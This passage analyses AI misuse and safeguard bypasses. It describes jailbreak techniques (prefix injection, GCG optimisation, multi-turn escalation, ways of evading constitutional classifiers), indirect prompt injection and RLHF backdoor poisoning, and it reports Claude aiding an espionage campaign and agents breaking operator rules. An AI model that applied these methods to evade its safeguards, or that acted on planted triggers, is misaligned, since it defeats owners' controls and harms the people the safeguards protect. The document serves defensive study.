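Suppose a security engineer wants an exploit for a particular flaw. If the engineer asks Fable openly, Opus 4.8 replies and the engineer has bypassed nothing. If the engineer disguises the request and gets it past Fable's filter, that is misuse, even if the engineer is honest and means to repair the flaw. If the engineer works for an organisation with access to Mythos and asks there, no filter blocks the request, so it is not misuse, even if the engineer plans to blackmail someone with the exploit. The same parameters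 could produce the same code in the last two cases. The classification depends on whether the engineer bypassed a filter, not on the engineer's intent or the output.

A user could still misuse a Mythos model. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, an earlier version, it lifted the safeguards only in some areas, and users could try to get around the remaining ones.

Someone who lies on the application form to get access to Mythos comes closer to misuse than someone who logs in with a stolen password, because NIST counts user vetting as a defence. But the applicant deceives the people or software checking the application and leaves the model's own defences untouched, so "fraud" describes this better than "misuse".

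### Bypasses that do little harm

A filter can block requests that its owner doesn't mean to refuse. Anthropic's June announcement of the first Fable model, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that the company tuned conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests they caught were harmless. A user who tricked the filter into passing one of those harmless requests would still have committed misuse, even though Anthropic had no wish to refuse it.

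A mild bypass can have large consequences. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Amazon researchers found soon after the model's release. The jailbreak got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. Anthropic said the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to its Mythos-level models. But the US government responded to the report of the jailbreak with export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

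The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic and the US government could agree that this was a jailbreak and still take very different views of its seriousness. The definition of misuse does not cover how serious an attack is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, which would supplement the yes-or-no classification.

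### How much harmful use involves a bypass

The fraudster in the table and the spies both caused harm, but only the spies had to bypass a safeguard. If most harmful users are like the fraudster, stronger safeguards against jailbreaks will prevent less harm than their developers might hope.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to count cases of misuse. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, gathered media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a manual search and a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites. Removing duplicates and irrelevant reports left 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently identified the tactics in each report and settled disagreements by discussion. They revised their categories of tactics as new patterns appeared, and a case could involve several tactics.

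"Generative AI Misuse: A Taxonomy of Tactics and Insights from Real-World Data" defines misuse much more broadly than NIST does, as any deliberate use of generative AI that may cause harm, as well as attacks on generative AI systems. It separates tactics that exploit a system's capabilities, such as cloning a politician's voice for a fake phone call, from tactics that compromise the system itself, such as jailbreaking, prompt injection, data poisoning and the theft of training data.

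Nearly nine out of ten cases involved exploiting capabilities. Impersonating real people was the most common tactic, followed by creating fake online personas. The most frequent goals were to influence public opinion (27%), make money (21%) and commit fraud (18%).

Researchers looking for weaknesses carried out most of the attacks on the systems themselves. Marchal and colleagues recorded jailbreaking four times, always as research, and found only two real-world compromises of any kind. One was a tool that lets artists alter their images to spoil any model trained on them without permission. Spoiling a model this way is an attack on its integrity or availability. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored answers. It could count as misuse under the 2025 definition, but only if its makers had removed safeguards from a model that had them.

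On these figures, at most one of the 191 cases was misuse in NIST's sense outside a research setting. The true number could be much higher. The researchers could record only what journalists had written, and an article about fake nude photographs may not explain how someone got an image generator to make them. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may go unreported, and that the press may cover some kinds of harm more than others.

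The study's categories also differ from NIST's. For example, it classifies as prompt injection a case where ChatGPT lists problematic websites for a user who claims to want to avoid them. NIST would call that a jailbreak. Developers have also added safeguards since the study, so someone with the same aim today is more likely to encounter one.

More recent evidence comes from companies that investigate attackers on their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). Anthropic reports that sophisticated groups continually test its safeguards and try to get round them. Nearly all the bypasses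 that Marchal and colleagues could find were research demonstrations, but this report and the 2025 espionage campaign show that bypasses now also happen outside research.

Anthropic's cases do not show how common such attacks are, because the company chose the most notable and novel ones and says that they are not typical. Anthropic also sees only its own platform, so its records leave out anyone who downloads a model without safeguards and runs it privately.

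Apart from one distillation case, none of the operations used a Fable or Mythos model. This doesn't show that their stronger safeguards were the reason, because the public had Fable 5 for little more than two months of the period. It came out on 9 June and was unavailable for most of that month.

Much harmful use evidently needs no bypass, but nobody has measured what share requires one. Marchal and colleagues recommend countering the deceptive uses that dominated their sample with measures aimed at the audience, such as "prebunking", which teaches people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it.

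### Is misuse just an integrity violation?

A sceptic might argue that NIST did not need a separate class for misuse, because a jailbreak already fits the definition of an integrity violation. The owner of a chatbot intends it to refuse certain requests, but a jailbroken chatbot produces what the attacker wants.

The predictive half of the taxonomy strengthens this argument, because Vassilev and colleagues place evasion under integrity there. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it, as when a spammer disguises an email to get past a spam filter. A chatbot's safety filter is also a classifier, so a user who sneaks a forbidden request past it has carried out an evasion attack.

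Most successful jailbreaks meet the definitions of both misuse and an integrity violation, as the sceptic says. The argument for a separate class rests on who relies on the output. Vassilev and colleagues explain integrity violations partly through trust: people depend on AI systems for research and other work, and an attacker can use that trust against them. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the one relying on the output and wants it to be correct. A model that writes working malicious software has done the task well, but its owner didn't want it to do that task.

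The two problems also need different defences. Training a model to prioritise its user's instructions over those on a web page helps prevent hijacking, but does not protect against a user who is the attacker.

Not every attack by a user is misuse. Vassilev and colleagues list three goals for such attacks: enabling misuse, invading privacy and violating integrity. Their example of an integrity attack is a user who manipulates an agent's tools, perhaps by running commands on the database behind it. A reasonable way to tell misuse from an integrity attack is to consider what the system's owner would complain about. The attack was on integrity if the system did its job wrongly, and it was misuse if the system competently did something the owner had barred. A user who talks an agent out of a refusal and gets it to corrupt a database has done both.

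### The owner's power to define an attack

A more political weakness of the class is that the owner in effect decides what counts as an attack, because the owner's restrictions are the standard. If a government bars its chatbot from discussing a massacre, a citizen who tricks it into answering is an attacker under the 2025 definition. An owner who removes every safeguard can truthfully report no misuse, because there are no restrictions left to bypass.

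Owners also change what counts as misuse over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. A biologist who disguised a harmless question to get it past the filter in July committed misuse, even though the same question might have needed no disguise by September.

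Much of computer security depends on the owner's permission in the same way. Opening a file may be a crime or a normal part of someone's job, depending on whether its owner allowed it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, repeats an official US definition of a cybersecurity incident that includes violations of "acceptable use policies". This definition goes further than the definition of misuse, which requires a technical restriction and not just a written rule.

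Calling someone an attacker also doesn't settle whether they did wrong. The Amazon researchers attacked Fable 5, and their work led to a better safeguard. The citizen with the censored chatbot would be an attacker with a good reason.

Owners are also not entirely free to decide what counts as misuse. Poireault reports that Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's filter in response to the US government's concerns, and that government researchers tested it.

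The objection does hold against using the number of misuse cases as a measure of safety, because a company could halve its count by strengthening its safeguards or by removing some of them. Comparisons between companies, or between years at the same company, need to include the restrictions in force and a separate record of harm.

### When the attacker is not the user

A hijacked agent is the hardest case in the table because it involves three parties: the user, the owner who restricts the agent, and the outsider who plants instructions for it.

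The definition concerns restrictions on what people may use the system for. An indirect prompt injection does not circumvent one merely by getting past the agent's defences against planted instructions. Developers train models to give these instructions less weight than the user's, and they add filters to detect them. Both defences are meant to stop outsiders from giving the agent orders. They add to the difficulty of classifying an attack because getting past them can look like circumventing a technical restriction on use.

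An attack that gets past that defence and spends the user's money therefore violates the user's interests, so it counts as an integrity attack. Stealing the user's emails would count as a privacy attack.

Indirect injection is also misuse when the planted text makes the system do something its owner has barred for everyone. Suppose a hostile web page causes a news assistant to produce racist abuse that its safety training would normally prevent. This counts as misuse because the definition does not require the attacker to be the user. On this reading, NIST's diagram is right to link indirect injection with misuse, even though the chapter on the technique lists only the other three objectives. The case should also be labelled an integrity attack, because the user asked for news and got abuse.

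An attack is still misuse when the user plants the malicious text in an outside resource. For example, someone might put a jailbreak on their own web page and ask a chatbot to read it, hoping that the chatbot's filter checks only what users type. The jailbreak arrives through an outside resource, as in an indirect injection, but there is no third party. The investigator should record resource control as the attacker's capability.

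The 2025 edition does not settle how to classify attacks on restrictions that both limit use and protect the user. For example, an owner might require an agent to get its user's approval before making any payment. An attacker who uses a web page to make the agent skip that step has bypassed a limit on the agent's actions, but that limit also protects the user. Integrity is the safer primary label, because the agent has failed its user whether the restriction is seen as a limit or a protection.

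In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA drew a related boundary by defining an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. In a footnote, they classify actions that result from a hostile prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so these are not the primary cause of a control incident.

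The definition therefore excludes the hijacked agent. It also excludes Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign, because Claude acted on the spies' orders. The definition includes an agent that breaks its operator's rules without anyone directing it to, but this case doesn't meet the first test for misuse because no person set out to get around anything.

The boundary is less clear when an attacker's instruction leads an AI agent to do something the attacker did not ask for. A planted message might tell an agent to copy a file, and the agent might break into another computer to get the file. The attacker directed the copying but perhaps not the break-in. To decide which actions the attacker directed, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it did.

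## Bypassing restrictions through prompts

Prompting is the easiest route to misuse because it requires only query access, which every chatbot user has. The attacker cannot alter the model or its training data, so they must find an input that the existing safeguards handle badly.

### Why trained refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposes the usual explanation, which is that safety training fails in two ways. One, called competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which these aims conflict.

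One example is prefix injection, in which the user tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful, cooperative phrase. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal then becomes improbable, because refusals rarely follow such openings in the text the model learned from. Part of the problem, according to later research, is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. In a related attack, refusal suppression, the user forbids the phrases that models normally use to refuse. Cover stories about research or teaching exploit the same conflict, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), because they strengthen the model's tendency to help.

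The other failure is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of text than pre-training. Attackers exploit it with rare languages, ciphers, computer encodings and pictures made of typed characters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests whether a model that resists several techniques individually gives way when an attacker combines them. The combination may work because it is further from anything in the model's safety training.

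The two failures need different fixes. A developer can add refusals in a neglected language to the training data, but cannot train a model to stop following instructions without ruining the product. The explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but finds that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

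### How attackers find a prompt that works

People wrote the first jailbreaks by trial and error, and many still do. They invent fictional settings, adopt professional roles, encode the request or break it into innocent-looking pieces. Much of this relies on ambiguity. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief, and a filter that blocks the thief will also block some of the others.

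Optimisation-based attacks turn the search into a calculation. Let x be the forbidden request, s a string of tokens that the attacker adds to it, and y the opening words of a cooperative answer. The attacker looks for the s that maximises

log P(y | x, s) = Σ log P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

which is the log-probability that the model will begin its answer with y. The aim is the same as in prefix injection, except that the attacker does not ask for the opening and instead searches for a string that makes it likely.

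The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the objective, to choose promising substitutions. It then tests them, keeps the best and repeats. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG takes 256,000 queries, 512 in each of 500 steps, to produce a string of only 20 tokens.

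Computing gradients requires the model's parameters, so attackers usually run the search on an open-weight model. The resulting string sometimes works on closed models too, probably because models trained on overlapping text with similar methods represent language in similar ways. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising one string against several models and several requests at once, which eliminates strings that exploit a quirk of a single model. Early strings looked like gibberish, so a filter that blocks highly improbable text could catch many of them.

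Such a filter does little to stop prompts that another language model has written in ordinary prose. In these model-generated attacks, software proposes prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the best candidates and updates its next proposals. Nasr and colleagues used two versions, neither of which needed the target's parameters. In one, reinforcement learning adjusted the attacking model's parameters to make successful prompts more likely. In the other, a language model rewrote the most promising candidates.

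A multi-turn attack spreads the request over a conversation. The user starts with something harmless and escalates gradually, often by referring to the model's earlier replies. A filter that checks each message separately can miss this escalation, so owners need safeguards that consider the whole conversation, and preferably several conversations from the same account. OpenAI reports improving this ability in the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model.

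All these attacks exploit weaknesses that the developer left by accident. An attacker who has poisoned the training data may instead have a private trigger phrase that works as a jailbreak.

### What counts as a success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, but the figure depends heavily on the test prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of about 14% on one set of prompts and 86% on another for models with refusal training but no filters.

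The lower figure comes from prompts written by people Anthropic had invited to attack its filters. Many reworded the forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, and even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer only 16% of the time. For the higher figure, software generated the jailbreaks, and the researchers discarded any that failed on a model without safety training. The questions and grading standards also differed. Neither figure is a general measure of how well refusal training works.

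The simplest way to judge a jailbreak is to count any response that is not a refusal as a success, but this overstates the harm because jailbreaks often make the answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by testing Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly. With two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the output, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

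A stricter judge compares the answer with one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues had one language model list the important points in answers from such a model, and another count how many appeared in the attacker's result. Some attackers exploited this by obtaining very long answers that covered many of the points, and others by asking a milder question whose answer happened to overlap with the list. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because they found automated judges unreliable.

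How widely a jailbreak works also matters. A single-request jailbreak obtains one forbidden answer, whereas a universal jailbreak works on the vast majority of requests in a subject area. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because an untrained person trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct, detailed help with many steps and could not check the answers.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity considers four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever the other factors. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The rating is higher if this happens in December 2021, before any other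 tool can find the flaw, and drops to zero if it happens today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the jailbreak was real. The dispute matters less for NIST's classification, which appears to include failed attempts.

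### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
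| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who tries 100 times. If each attempt becomes ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many. This helps when attempts cost money or lead to a ban, but matters little when a script can send thousands for free.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects another. If the owner sets the model to choose the most probable token every time, sending an identical prompt 100 times is close to sending it once. Some requests are also much harder to unlock than others. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, four reports obtained an adequate answer to the hardest question, compared with over 30 for the easiest. Suppose half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1%, but the chance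 of unlocking a randomly chosen request in 100 attempts is 43% instead of the formula's 63%, and no number of attempts will raise it above 50%.

Attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first. But a model's owner who notices a run of blocked requests can suspend the account or tighten the safeguards on it. OpenAI applies more conservative limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

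An attacker who needs several answers is less likely to get them all if success at each step is independent of the others. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model as a simplification, and retries would improve the attacker's odds. The calculation would not apply to a universal jailbreak, since whatever works for one step is likely to work for the rest.

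### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a defence by counting how many known jailbreaks it stops is misleading, because a real attacker will study the defence and change the attack. They tested 12 published defences, giving attackers ample computing power and adapting the attacks to each defence. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

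The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, filters, and tests meant to be hidden from attackers. Defensive instructions took almost no effort to add but did not measurably change which kinds of attack worked. Training on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect models from new ones. Filters stopped some unsophisticated attacks, but the successful prompts often looked so ordinary that a filter could not catch them without blocking many more harmless requests.

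People remained better attackers than software. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the participants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

Only two of the 12 defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks, and both failed against at least 96% of attacks. Most of the others targeted prompt injections by outsiders, so the study provides broader evidence about hostile prompts in general than about misuse. It measures whether a defence can fail, not how much effort an ordinary attacker would need. It did not include the larger filters that Anthropic was developing.

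### Filters before and after the model

Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers, after the "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that defines what they should block. For chemical weapons, for example, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these samples and puts them into known jailbreak formats, and the developers train the filters on the results. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the rules and generate more examples.

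In the 2025 design, an input classifier checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier rescores the answer after each token and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold. A user may disguise a request well enough to pass the input classifier, but the output classifier can still catch the forbidden answer as the model produces it.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report had seemed to, but only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged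 the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with more examples of harmless requests. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without filters, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of software-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. Human attackers had not tested the newer version, and the 4,720 hours they spent attacking the prototype are little evidence of its successor's strength.

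Further attacks broke the two-filter design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered pieces of a request through a long, benign document for the model to reassemble, and others who had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. The output classifier could not recognise the replacements because it did not have the prompt that explained them. Four jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours' work each, got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

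The obvious fix was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues offset this by running a lightweight first check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing. They estimate that on one open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger it.

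The table gives their results. An attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Added computation (two-filter design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
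| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported, but the evidence that the last system is the most robust is weaker. If it were exactly as weak as the two-stage classifier, 198,000 independent queries would turn up 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, but they found none in the two-stage system either. Experts outside the programme later found one in the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

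### How much effort a jailbreak takes

If every system eventually fails, the time it takes to break one is more informative than whether it can be broken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks for requests about biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes to break the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to break the later one with a new technique, roughly 40 times as much expert effort.

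This is real progress, but it was seen in two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and safeguards in other subjects were often much easier to bypass. More capable models were not noticeably more robust, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

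The time experts need is also an imperfect guide to how long other attackers would take. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, and its testers may have unusual advantages. For one round of testing, OpenAI gave them unreleased safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and access to the written reasoning of its safety monitors. More recently, they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

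Developers now publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% were all successful attacks and attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The refusal rate covers only the model's trained refusals, and OpenAI also uses filters and looks for suspicious accounts. It tests new models against jailbreaks that worked in the past and new automated attacks. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals from GPT-6 Astra than from the earlier model.

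Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the top grade on the company's draft scale, so this does not rule out milder ones. Because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, Anthropic gave its filters a wider safety margin, so they deliberately block some harmless requests close to the forbidden ones. Even so, the filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though more than those of Claude Opus 5. Without the extra filters, however, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

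### Does mathematics rule out a perfect filter?

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 aims to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Vassilev, the lead author of the taxonomy, set out the argument in the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) and published it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

The theorem concerns a policy, Π, and the set of prompts it blocks, Γ. A checker, C, is a program that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p and returns 1 if and only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement T about the prompts in Γ such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p, so the checker can never verify T.

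Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited and that Γ is infinite. The last assumption is easy to justify, because someone can always make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text. The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem.

1. Take a number n and let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt in Γ.
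2. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T must be true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that case, and output x.
4. That program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If n is large, the whole program is shorter than n.
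5. A program shorter than n has now output x, which contradicts T. The checker therefore cannot verify T for any prompt, although T is true for infinitely many.

The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. The prompts in question also come from Γ, so the policy already blocks them. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but gives no argument connecting the two. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it as much as to any other filter, yet no jailbreak can get past it.

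Vassilev also offers a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The proof has two cases. In one, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so T is false for all of those prompts, and a checker's failure to prove T does not show a weakness in the checker.

The theorem rules out a checker that can prove every truth about the prompts it handles, but a filter does not need to prove anything. It can block uncertain cases, as Anthropic's safety margin does, although this means refusing more harmless requests. The practical difficulty, which the theorem does not address, is blocking hostile prompts while allowing the ordinary ones that resemble them.

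NIST's broader conclusion that some prompt will always defeat a system's guardrails may still be right for any system people would want to use. The better evidence for it comes from experiments. For example, the UK institute broke every system it tested. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also considers it probably impossible to make a model fully robust.

Vassilev's advice does not depend on the proof either. He recommends that owners keep searching for new hostile prompts, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. His goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. The proof gives no method of attack, success rate or cost, so owners can judge progress towards that goal only by testing.

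## Bypassing restrictions by poisoning training data

An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a backdoor whose trigger works as a jailbreak. The attacker has to act before training ends and cannot control what else the developer does. But they do not have to search for a jailbreak, and other people are unlikely to find the trigger by trial and error.

### How a trigger becomes tied to compliance

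A poisoned example for this purpose consists of a harmful request, the trigger and a helpful answer. The developer's own data contains harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. These clean examples make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, while the poisoned ones make it more likely to comply when the trigger is present. Only the trigger consistently separates the two groups, so a model that fits both will base its answer on whether the trigger is present. It still refuses harmful requests without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests don't reveal the problem.

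Such data can enter at three main points. One is pre-training, which uses text from the public web, where anyone can write. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) gives the example of Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers train on. An attacker who times an edit well can get it into a snapshot before volunteers remove it. Earlier research estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one open training dataset, so these edits could affect just under 0.3% of that dataset.

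Another entry point is instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Developers often get the sample requests and answers from contractors or public collections, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes attackers who upload a compromised dataset and wait for others to download it. (A customer who uploads harmful examples to a company's fine-tuning service has model control instead.)

The last is the human preference ratings used in RLHF. A malicious rater can add the trigger to a harmful prompt and mark the more harmful of two answers as better.

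### Which poisoning is misuse

A jailbreak backdoor lets people who know its trigger bypass the model's refusals, which stay in place for everyone else. Planting one fits NIST's definition of misuse. This includes poisoning pre-training data before the developer has trained any refusals, because the definition covers anyone who "seeks" to circumvent a restriction, and the attacker is preparing to do that. Using the trigger later is also misuse, even if the user bought it from whoever planted the backdoor. In that case, an incident record should list training data control for the person who planted it and query access for the person who used it.

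Most research on poisoning concerns other effects, which belong under other objectives.

| What the poisoned model does | Objective |
|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests when it sees the trigger | Misuse |
| Produces gibberish when it sees the trigger | Availability or integrity |
| Refuses harmless requests when it sees the trigger | Availability |
| Repeats its confidential prompt when it sees the trigger | Privacy |
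| Switches from English to German when it sees the trigger | Integrity |
| Favours one brand over another, with no trigger needed | Integrity |
| Runs the attacker's commands on a user's computer | Integrity |

Researchers call the gibberish attack "denial of service", which suggests an attack on availability. Vassilev and colleagues, however, describe degenerate answers to particular queries as targeted poisoning, which their index for generative AI lists under integrity. The attack is not misuse in either case, because the attacker obtains nothing that the owner had forbidden.

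### Poisoned human feedback

Earlier backdoors in language models mostly had narrow effects, such as making a model speak badly of a chosen company. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests in general, the first clear case of poisoning as misuse.

They simulated a malicious rater by altering a public Anthropic dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers for harmlessness. In a random share of about 42,500 comparisons, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They wanted the reward model, r, to score answers to a prompt p normally without the trigger and the other way round with it:

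r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + t, harmful) > r(p + t, safe)

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Before any poisoning, a reward model with seven billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, the figure with the trigger fell to 42.5%. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%. The figure without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer who checked only clean prompts would not have noticed the attack.

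Corrupting the chatbot itself was much harder. Rando and Tramèr used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, to corrupt either one. In reinforcement learning, the attacker cannot write the model's answers, so the model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest raters often disagree.

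Poisoning 3% of the data was enough if the developer ran the reinforcement learning over the data twice, or if the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder. The murder backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. The general backdoor worked on subjects missing from the poisoned data, but not when Rando and Tramèr used supervised fine-tuning alone.

Rando and Tramèr had an uncorrupted reward model score the answers to 224 test prompts, and did not report an attack success rate. The scores clearly dropped once the poisoning rate reached 5%, which they consider probably impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that the developer reused the same prompts for both stages and did not check the ratings.

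### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

These figures are percentages, which is how researchers generally measured poisoning for years. If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are safer because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

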